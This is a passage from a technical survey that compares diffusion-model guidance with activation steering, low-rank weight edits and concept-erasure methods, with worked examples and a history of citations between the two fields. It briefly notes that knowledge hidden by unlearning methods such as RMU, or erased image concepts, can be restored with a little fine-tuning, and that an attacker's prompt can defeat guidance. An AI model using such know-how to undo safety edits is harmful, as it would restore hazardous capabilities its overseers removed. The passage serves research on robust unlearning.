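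The amount of further training needed to restore erased knowledge is also hard to compare. Researchers restored concepts erased with ESD and UCE in minutes on one consumer graphics card, and they recovered hazardous knowledge hidden by RMU by training on ten examples. But the training in the image tests may have partly retaught the concepts. O'Brien and colleagues' language models, which were trained on filtered data, resisted far more further training than models edited with any of these methods. Stable Diffusion 2.0's training-data filter missed a lot, and it is an open question whether a stricter filter would make an image model as resistant as those language models.

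Researchers in both fields usually check for side effects with broad averages, such as FID on everyday captions or accuracy on MMLU, which can hide damage to related concepts. Li and colleagues looked at individual subjects and found that CUT left accuracy on college biology and computer science mostly intact but greatly reduced it on virology and computer security. These two subjects are the closest to the erased material, and people working on vaccines or network defence would need them. Erasing one dog breed or flower from an image model similarly damages its images of other breeds or flowers.

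## How the methods compare

Each of the main methods starts from the difference between two quantities that a network computes. The table shows how each method uses that difference.

| Method | What it contrasts | Where the difference goes | Recomputed for each input? | Stays in the model? | Cost at run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier guidance | The requested label and the classifier's average over all labels | Output | Yes, at every step | No | A forward and a backward pass through the classifier at each step |
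| Classifier-free guidance | Predictions with and without the prompt | Output | Yes, at every step | No | A second pass through the whole model at each step |
| ESD | Predictions with and without the concept | Weights | No | Yes | None |
| UCE | Keys and values for the erased text and for a replacement | Weights | No | Yes | None |
| Concept Sliders | Predictions for two opposite prompts | Weights, through a LoRA | No | Only while attached | None once merged |
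| Activation Addition | Activations on two opposite prompts | Activations at one layer | No | No | One vector addition |

Classifier guidance contrasts the target label with the full set of labels, even though the classifier runs only once per denoising step. The classifier's log p(y|x) is the target label's logit minus the log of the summed exponentials of all the logits. Its gradient is therefore the gradient of the target label's logit minus the probability-weighted average of all the logits' gradients.

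### Guidance on logits is steering at the last layer

A language model computes its logits as z = Uh. Here h is the last hidden state, after the final normalisation, and U is a fixed matrix with one row per token. Call the state h_c when the model runs with the prompt and h₀ when it runs without. Guidance on the logits then gives

Uh₀ + s · (Uh_c − Uh₀) = U · [h_c + (s − 1)(h_c − h₀)]

Guidance therefore has exactly the same effect as adding (s − 1) times the difference between the two hidden states to the conditional hidden state.

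Suppose the states have two coordinates, with h₀ = (2, 1) and h_c = (1, 2), so h_c − h₀ = (−1, 1). At s = 3, the steered state is (1, 2) + 2 · (−1, 1) = (−1, 4).

| Token | Row of U | Logit without prompt | Logit with prompt | Logit from the steered state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The guidance formula gives the same last column. For token B, the result is 1 + 3 · (2 − 1) = 4. Token C was the most likely both with and without the prompt, but B overtakes it with guidance because the prompt raised B's logit. Sanchez and colleagues describe guidance both as a reweighting of probabilities and as a step in a latent space away from the unconditional vector.

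Unlike a stored steering vector, the vector in this equation changes with every token, since both hidden states depend on the text so far. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) works out what a stored vector does in a simplified language model, where steering acts directly on the logits. The vector multiplies the probability of each token v by exp(α · M(v)), where α is the strength and M(v) is the token's average log probability after the positive prompts minus its average after the negative ones. If a token has a probability of 20% after each positive prompt and 5% after each negative one, steering at α = 1 makes it four times as likely before rescaling, whatever the user has written.

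Adding a stored vector at the last layer raises or lowers each word's score by a fixed amount, whatever the text. This may partly explain why Activation Addition worked better in earlier layers, where the layers that follow can still adapt the vector's effect to the text.

### Low-rank edits are steering vectors with a gate

A rank-one LoRA adds α(a·x)b to a layer's output, so Meral and colleagues describe it as a steering vector b whose weight, a·x, depends on the input. If a·x is 2 for one token and 0 for another, the first token's output changes by 2αb and the second's stays the same. A rank-r LoRA adds r such vectors, each with its own weight. An ordinary steering vector always has a weight of 1, so adding it is the same as changing the layer's bias, the constant that many layers add to their output. Turner and colleagues call their vectors "virtual bias terms".

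UCE also fits this description exactly when it erases a single concept. Let c be the text vector of the erased concept, c* that of its replacement, and S the sum of the products cⱼcⱼᵀ over the preserved concepts. The closed-form solution of Gandikota and colleagues then rearranges to

W = W₀ + baᵀ, with b = W₀(c* − c) and a = (ccᵀ + S)⁻¹c

The direction b is the old layer's output for the replacement minus its output for the erased concept, much like the contrast between two prompts in Activation Addition. The vector a sets how much of this difference is added for each text vector. In the earlier two-dimensional UCE example, b is (−1, 0) and a is (0.82, −0.24). The gate is 0.82 for the erased vector (1, 0), 0.30 for its neighbour (0.6, 0.8) and −0.24 for (0, 1). These values match the errors and shifts in that example, so interference in UCE comes from a gate that isn't zero for other concepts.

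Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, do the reverse, turning a weight change into a steering vector. They multiply the weight change by a strength, differentiate a layer's activations with respect to that strength at zero, and average the result over many inputs. For a single linear layer, this gives the weight change times the average input. With the gates of 2 and 0 above, the steering vector is b, which is too little for the first token and too much for the second.

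Their bound on the average square of this error is L²Q²/2, where L is the largest distance between two inputs and Q limits how fast the derivative can change from one input to another. One fixed vector is therefore enough if the inputs are similar or if the effect of the weight change hardly depends on them. A further error grows with the square of the strength. In their tests on language models, these vectors controlled both single behaviours and combinations of behaviours more accurately than existing steering methods.

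### Training the difference into the weights

ESD and Concept Sliders have no such closed formula, but their training targets are guidance formulas. ESD's target is classifier-free guidance with s = −η. A slider's target is the combination of three predictions that FreeSliders computes while sampling. If training succeeded perfectly, one pass through the edited model would give the same result as combining two or three passes through the original, so these methods need no extra passes at run time.

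Ordinary guidance at run time then multiplies the trained difference. For the prompt c, an ESD model trained at η = 1 and sampled at s = 7.5 behaves like the original model with a guidance scale of −7.5, provided that training hasn't changed the prediction for a blank prompt.

The equivalence holds only where training has matched the target. ESD trains on the concept's name, and the formula doesn't determine how the edited network responds to a paraphrase. Guidance doesn't have this problem, because it runs the original network on whatever prompt the user gives.

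### What happens before the last layer

Image networks usually end in a linear layer too, so applying guidance to a noise prediction is also equivalent to adding a vector just before that layer. The equivalence fails for vectors added earlier in the network because they then pass through nonlinear layers.

*Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a language model that generates text by removing noise from word embeddings, the vectors that represent words. Guidance can act on the predicted embedding or, one stage earlier, on the logits that a softmax turns into weights for averaging the embeddings.

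Suppose a vocabulary has two words, with embeddings 0 and 1, and the second word has a probability of 50% without the prompt and 80% with it. Without guidance (s = 1), both methods give an average embedding of 0.8. At s = 3, guidance on the embedding gives 0.5 + 3 · 0.3 = 1.4, which the softmax could never produce because it lies outside the range between the two embeddings. Guidance on the logits raises the odds of the second word from 4:1 to 64:1, which gives an average of about 0.98.

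More generally, editing a network's output can give a result outside the range of what the network produces, while a change made inside the network still passes through the remaining layers. The result is then always something those layers can compute, though it may not be what the user wanted.

Weight changes and activation changes also differ once nonlinear layers are involved. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show that small changes of either kind have closely matching effects inside a transformer's feed-forward layers. The two still differ because such a layer adds a nonlinear function of its input to the input itself.

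A toy layer that outputs x + W · max(0, x) shows why. With W = 1, the inputs 1 and −1 give 2 and −1. Changing W to 3 gives 4 and −1, since W is multiplied by 0 for the second input. If W stays at 1, adding 2 to each output gives 4 and 1, and doubling each output gives 4 and −2.

In one set of experiments on language models, steering after each layer came within 0.2 to 0.9% of full fine-tuning on average while training 0.04% as many parameters. The steering was gated, meaning the shifts were learned functions of the activations, so this result doesn't show that one fixed vector would do as well. Training weights and shifts together did up to 3.8% better than training either alone, which suggests that each can do things the other can't.

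### Probability and geometry

Guidance follows from Bayes' rule, which holds separately for every noisy image, so it doesn't require the network to represent a concept in any particular way. Even if a network used completely different activations for a smile on each face, the difference between its predictions with and without "smiling" would still point toward a smile, provided the predictions were accurate.

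Probability theory explains why guidance pushes samples in a sensible direction, but it doesn't guarantee where they end up. *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) tests Bayes' rule on trained models, using numbers clustered around −1 and 1. By that rule, an unconditional model guided by a classifier at scale 1 should behave like a conditional model, but with a linear classifier, a noticeable share of the guided samples belonged to the wrong class. Bradley and Nakkiran showed that at higher scales, even exact scores don't give the distribution in the formula.

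A fixed steering vector works only if one direction in the activations means roughly the same thing for many inputs, as the linear representation hypothesis predicts. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, argue that steering needs only approximately linear structure that is common and stable enough for an added vector to have a predictable effect, even if the hypothesis isn't true of every concept, layer or model. This is a reasonable defence, but it means that someone has to check each new vector on many inputs.

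Steering vectors can have a probabilistic justification as well. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) interprets the difference between two average activations as the gradient of a log ratio of densities. Let p₊(h) and p₋(h) be the densities of activations on positive and negative prompts. In the simplest case, both are Gaussian, with means μ₊ and μ₋ and the same variance σ² in every direction. Then

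∇ log [p₊(h) / p₋(h)] = (μ₊ − μ₋)/σ²

This gradient does not depend on the activation h, so the same vector is correct for every activation. Concept Sliders use a gradient of the same form for images.

If the variances differ, the gradient depends on h. In one dimension, with a mean of 3 and variance of 0.5 for the positive prompts and a mean of 1 and variance of 1 for the negative ones, the gradient is 5 − h. It is 4 at h = 1, zero at h = 5 and negative beyond that, whereas a fixed vector would keep increasing h. The densities also describe only activations, so making an activation more typical of positive prompts doesn't guarantee that the model writes the desired text.

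*SEGA* (2023) tested whether a difference in noise predictions can be reused as a fixed vector in an image model. It computed the guidance for "glasses" on one image and added it unchanged while generating images from other prompts. The new images had glasses only when they started from the same noise as the first. This is probably because a noise prediction is a grid of image values, so it specifies where the glasses go, and images that start from the same noise tend to have similar layouts. Vectors in the U-Net's middle layer and in FLUX's text stream did transfer between images, so some internal differences can be stored and reused, while differences between outputs have to be recomputed when the starting noise changes.

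Recomputing also gives guidance a form of feedback. With 40 denoising steps, the sampler computes 40 differences, each on an image that already reflects the earlier pushes, and it can still revise the whole image. A language model under guidance also computes a new difference for each token, but it can't revise tokens it has already written. Activation Addition, by contrast, uses the same vector whether or not the text is already about the concept.

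### One method found twice?

Some exact results support treating guidance, steering and weight editing as a single method. At the last layer, guidance and steering are the same operation. A low-rank weight edit is a sum of gated steering vectors, and UCE derives both the vector and the gate from a contrast between two texts. Even where the operations aren't identical, they all subtract one computation from another that differs in one property, and use a number to set the strength.

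Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, take this view furthest for language models. They write fine-tuning of a layer, LoRA and steering vectors as one formula,

(W + m₁ · ΔW)h + (b + m₂ · Δb)

where b is now the layer's bias and m₁ and m₂ set the strength. On models from the Gemma and Qwen families, they measured how strongly each kind of change made the model prefer a concept and how well it still did its task. The three kinds gave similar curves. Preference first rose in proportion to the strength and then levelled off, while usefulness was highest near zero strength and fell on both sides. Xu and colleagues attribute the fall to activations leaving the region that the network learned to handle.

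Meral and colleagues' reinforcement-learning result adds support from image models, since constant vectors reproduced at least 90% of the reward gain from training the weights. Some research also combines methods from the two fields. *UniSteer* (2026) trains a flow-matching model to generate a language model's residual-stream activations from a written description. It randomly blanks the description during training, as developers of image models do, and then uses classifier-free guidance to control the generated activations.

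Those who see two methods can argue that subtracting a baseline is too common a step to define a method. Xu and colleagues' formula covers any change to a linear layer, useful or not, but it doesn't cover guidance, which combines the outputs of two separate runs. Similar curves are also weak evidence of a shared method, because almost any network will break under a strong enough intervention.

A fixed vector fails when the right direction varies between inputs, even if the model's predictions are perfect. Guidance can fail regardless of how neatly the activations are arranged, because it fails whenever its two predictions are wrong or nearly equal. This happens, for example, when an attacker's prompt imitates the negative prompt.

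In practice, users also have to set them separately. Meral and colleagues note that guidance multiplies a change in the conditional prediction by s and a change in the unconditional one by 1 − s. At s = 4.5, a steering vector that raises both predictions by 1 raises the guided prediction by 4.5 − 3.5 = 1, but a vector that raises only the conditional prediction by 1 raises the guided prediction by 4.5. In their experiments, vectors fitted to the conditional pass alone recovered more of the reward gain than the full set.

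Guidance and fixed steering vectors seem better described as two methods than as one. They coincide only if someone recomputes the vector for every input, and the main attraction of a steering vector is not having to do that. Both methods are used on images and on text. Guidance works on a language model's logits as well as on Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion 3.5 has been steered with constant vectors, as language models are in Activation Addition. Similarly, Concept Sliders have a language-model counterpart in LoRRA. Each of these image-text pairs is a better candidate for a single method discovered twice than guidance and steering vectors are.

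## Which papers cited which

The Concept Sliders paper cites the LoRRA paper, which came out only about a month earlier. LoRRA is the language-model counterpart of Concept Sliders, and the two may have been developed largely independently, since a month is little time to develop a method.

This section relies on a hand check of five papers from 2023, not a systematic count of citations. Two are on steering language models, and the other three are the papers on ESD, Concept Sliders and guidance for language models. Bibliographies can show links between papers, but a missing citation doesn't prove that the authors hadn't read something.

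### Two papers on steering

*Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), the earlier version of the team's paper on steering vectors, cites 56 works, including two papers on attribute vectors and the "smile vector" for faces. Turner's team also knew of other image work from the same period, such as a 2016 method that ages a face or adds glasses by moving along a direction in a network's features. All of this image work predates the diffusion models that took over image generation.

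*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), which introduced LoRRA, cites a different selection of earlier work. The table shows which works each paper cites.

| Earlier work | Activation Addition | Representation Engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic on word vectors | Yes | Yes |
| Directions in older image generators | Yes | Yes |
| Fact editing with ROME | Yes | Yes |
| Plug and Play Language Models | Yes | No |
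| ESD | No | Yes |
| Kwon and colleagues' steering in h-space | No | No |
| Classifier guidance | No | No |
| Classifier-free guidance | No | No |
| GeDi, which guides one language model with another | No | No |

So it is too simple to say that language researchers ignored image generation. Zou and colleagues cite ESD, a study of how Stable Diffusion represents the depth of a scene, and another on extracting training images from diffusion models. They also cite a 2023 paper by Wang and colleagues on editing generated images, which is probably *Concept Algebra*. What both bibliographies lack is guidance, including its use on language models. (The paper by Sanchez and colleagues came out only weeks before *Activation Addition*, so its absence there is no surprise. GeDi was three years old.)

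The missing citations make Activation Addition look more novel. Turner and colleagues list three differences from the earlier arithmetic on words and faces: their method computes the vector by running the model forward, with no training; it adds the vector to activations; and it lets the user specify the vector in ordinary language. Classifier-free guidance already had the first and third, at least once an image model had learned to work with blank prompts. Citing it would have narrowed the claim of novelty to activations and language models.

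Training with blank prompts prepares an image model for having several of its runs combined. GPT-2 had no such training, so Turner and colleagues reasonably treat it as a surprise that combining its runs works.

A table in *Activation Addition* sorts steering methods by how they find a direction and by whether they change weights or activations. It lists the paper's own method under activations, in the row for differences between pairs of prompts. The cell for methods that use such a difference to change the weights contains only "N/A". ESD, which had appeared in March 2023, almost fits that cell, but its second prompt is blank. Concept Sliders, published that November, fits it exactly.

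The same table contains one possible reference to diffusion models. It lists "Orgad 2023" next to ROME, among methods that change weights, but neither the 2023 version of the paper nor the October 2024 version has a matching entry in its bibliography. The best candidate is TIME, the method for editing Stable Diffusion's assumptions, since Orgad was its first author and it adapts ROME. But the row is for methods that search by gradient descent, and TIME uses a formula. Even if the reference is to TIME, the entry is little evidence of what Turner and colleagues took from it.

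The new version, from October 2024, cites a paper by Park, Choe and Veitch on the linear representation hypothesis. It still cites no papers on guidance or diffusion models, although there had been more than a year to add the image work.

Older image research influenced Activation Addition indirectly. Turner and colleagues call Plug and Play Language Models an early antecedent, and that method took its central idea from an image generator.

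### Citations in the other direction

The early image papers drew on language research more directly. The ESD paper cites both fact editing and self-debiasing, a method that Schick, Udupa and Schütze published in 2021 to make language models write less toxic text. Self-debiasing runs the model twice for each token, once normally and once after a sentence stating that the text contains, for example, threats. If a token v becomes more probable after that sentence, the method multiplies its normal probability by

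exp(−λ · [p(v|description) − p(v)])

where λ sets the strength. Tokens that don't become more probable keep their probability, before rescaling. Suppose a word has a probability of 10% normally and 30% after the description. At λ = 10, the factor is exp(−2), or about 0.14, and the word's probability falls to about 1.4%.

This is very close to a negative prompt and predates the use of negative prompts in Stable Diffusion. ESD differs because it trains the contrast into the weights, and because its formula both weakens whatever the concept's name made more likely and strengthens whatever the name made less likely.

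The link to fact editing is even closer, because some of the same people worked on both. UCE's formula comes from fact editing, through TIME and MEMIT.

Sanchez and colleagues applied guidance, a method from image generation, to text. They kept the method's name and cited the work it came from, so language researchers in 2023 could trace it to its source.

### The same people and funders

David Bau is the clearest link between the two fields. His group at Northeastern University developed ESD, UCE and Concept Sliders for image models, and he is also an author of ROME, MEMIT and ELM, which concern language models. Zou and colleagues cite at least seven papers that he co-wrote: three on vision networks and older image generators, three on language models or similar networks, and ESD. Turner and colleagues cite two, ROME and a study of a network trained on the board game Othello. Yonatan Belinkov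 also worked in both fields, as an author of ROME and MEMIT on language models and of TIME and UCE on image models.

Others moved between the fields, and their readers did not always follow them:

- Victor Veitch is an author of *Concept Algebra*, on image models, and of the paper on the linear representation hypothesis that Turner and colleagues added in 2024. Both papers rely on the notion of causally separable concepts. Turner and colleagues cite only the one on language.
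- Patrick Schramowski was the first author of a 2019 study that found a moral dimension in a language model's text vectors, and three years later of Safe Latent Diffusion. Zou and colleagues cite the first but not the second.
- Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg are among the authors of Inference-Time Intervention, a 2023 method that makes language models more truthful by shifting the outputs of selected attention heads. They also co-wrote the study of depth in Stable Diffusion.

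According to Turner and colleagues, Inference-Time Intervention was developed independently and is much like their own method. The main difference is that it needs labelled true and false statements. If two teams steering language models could find nearly the same method at the same time, parallel discoveries in images and text don't need a special explanation.

The funders overlap as well. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker with a programme on risks from advanced AI, supported Bau's group and Veitch. It also funded the Center for AI Safety, where Zou and several co-authors worked, and SERI MATS, the research training programme with which Turner and Thiergart were affiliated. The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grant-maker with similar concerns, supported the work on Activation Addition. The two groups had therefore probably heard of each other, but a common funder is weak evidence that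 they read each other's papers.

Where people published may matter more. Steering vectors developed partly in posts on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Zou and colleagues describe Activation Addition as the culmination of a series of blog posts, and they cite three more posts by Nina Rimsky, who later developed Contrastive Activation Addition with Turner and others. Research on guidance and erasure mostly went to machine learning and computer vision conferences, so a researcher who followed only the forum or only those conferences could easily miss the other research.

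### Two meanings of "concept erasure"

Zou and colleagues mention ESD in a list of five works on "concept erasure", and it is the only one of the five about stopping a model from producing something. In research on language models, the term instead means removing a property from a network's internal vectors so that a classifier can no longer detect it there.

Ravfogel and colleagues introduced an influential version in 2020. They train a linear classifier to predict a property, such as gender, from the vectors, delete the direction the classifier relies on, and repeat until new classifiers do no better than guessing. This can stop a program that ranks job applicants from using gender. Researchers can also test whether a language model depends on a property by removing it and checking whether the model's predictions get worse.

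LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, replaces the repeated training with a formula. It relies on the fact that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the average vector is the same with and without the property. Let δ be the difference between the two averages, μ the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix of the vectors. For a property that is either present or absent, LEACE replaces each vector x with

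x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

This edit moves the vectors the least, in average squared distance, of all the linear edits (with or without an added constant) that make the two averages equal.

Suppose that, in a set of four vectors, (0, 0) and (0, 2) lack the property and (2, 2) and (2, 4) have it. The averages of the two groups are (0, 1) and (2, 3), so δ is (2, 2), and the overall average is (1, 2). The covariance matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), and the formula reduces to subtracting (x₁ − 1) · (1, 1) from each vector, where x₁ is the vector's first coordinate.

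| Original vector | Has the property? | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | No | (1, 1) |
| (0, 2) | No | (1, 3) |
| (2, 2) | Yes | (1, 1) |
| (2, 4) | Yes | (1, 3) |

The two groups are now identical, while the variation within each group is still there.

Usually the groups become equal only on average. Suppose each vector is a single number, which is −1 or 1 equally often for cases that have the property and 0 for the others. Both groups already average 0, so LEACE changes nothing, and a linear classifier can't detect the property. But a classifier that squares the number first detects it every time. A neural network's later layers are nonlinear, so they could do something similar.

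LEACE and ESD are both described as erasing concepts, but LEACE's guarantee doesn't carry over to ESD. The "perfect" linear concept erasure in the LEACE paper's title refers to a theorem about linear classifiers, which doesn't guarantee that a model can't produce the concept. ESD trains only the model's output and doesn't require the concept to disappear from the activations, so an edited model could stop drawing churches while a linear classifier still found churches in its middle layers.

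In one respect, LEACE is more like steering vectors than like ESD, although LEACE and ESD are both called erasure methods. Many steering methods add a vector δ, the difference between two average activations, to a model. LEACE subtracts a multiple of δ that depends on the input.

The phrase "concept erasure" in a title doesn't show which sense of the term a paper uses. *LEACE: Perfect linear concept erasure in closed form*, by Belrose and colleagues, has a similar title to *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, from 2026, but the latter is about stopping image models from drawing things. The type of model doesn't settle the sense either, because ELM erases knowledge from language models in ESD's sense of the term. Counting citations by searching for "concept erasure" would therefore find links between the fields that reflect only shared wording. *Representation Engineering*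 is a mild example, since it lists ESD in a passage on editing facts in language models without mentioning that ESD works on images.

### Papers that draw on both

Work that uses both lines of research is easier to find from 2024 on. ELM came from Bau's group, and its main competitor, RMU, came from steering researchers. RMU's two lead authors, Nathaniel Li and Alexander Pan, also co-wrote *Representation Engineering*. Activation Transport, which works on both kinds of model, also appeared in 2024.

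By 2026, some researchers, such as Staniszewski and colleagues, treated steering vectors as a standard tool for diffusion models. Meral and colleagues titled their paper *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, and Butt and colleagues used FLUX to test the linear representation hypothesis, which had mostly been studied in language models. Ideas also moved from diffusion models to language models, as when *UniSteer* applied classifier-free guidance to steering language models.

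These papers are about the overlap between the fields, so they would cite both. They don't show how often an ordinary paper on steering vectors now mentions guidance, or how often a paper on erasing concepts from images mentions the relearning tests that language researchers use. Counting these mentions in a random sample of recent papers would answer that.
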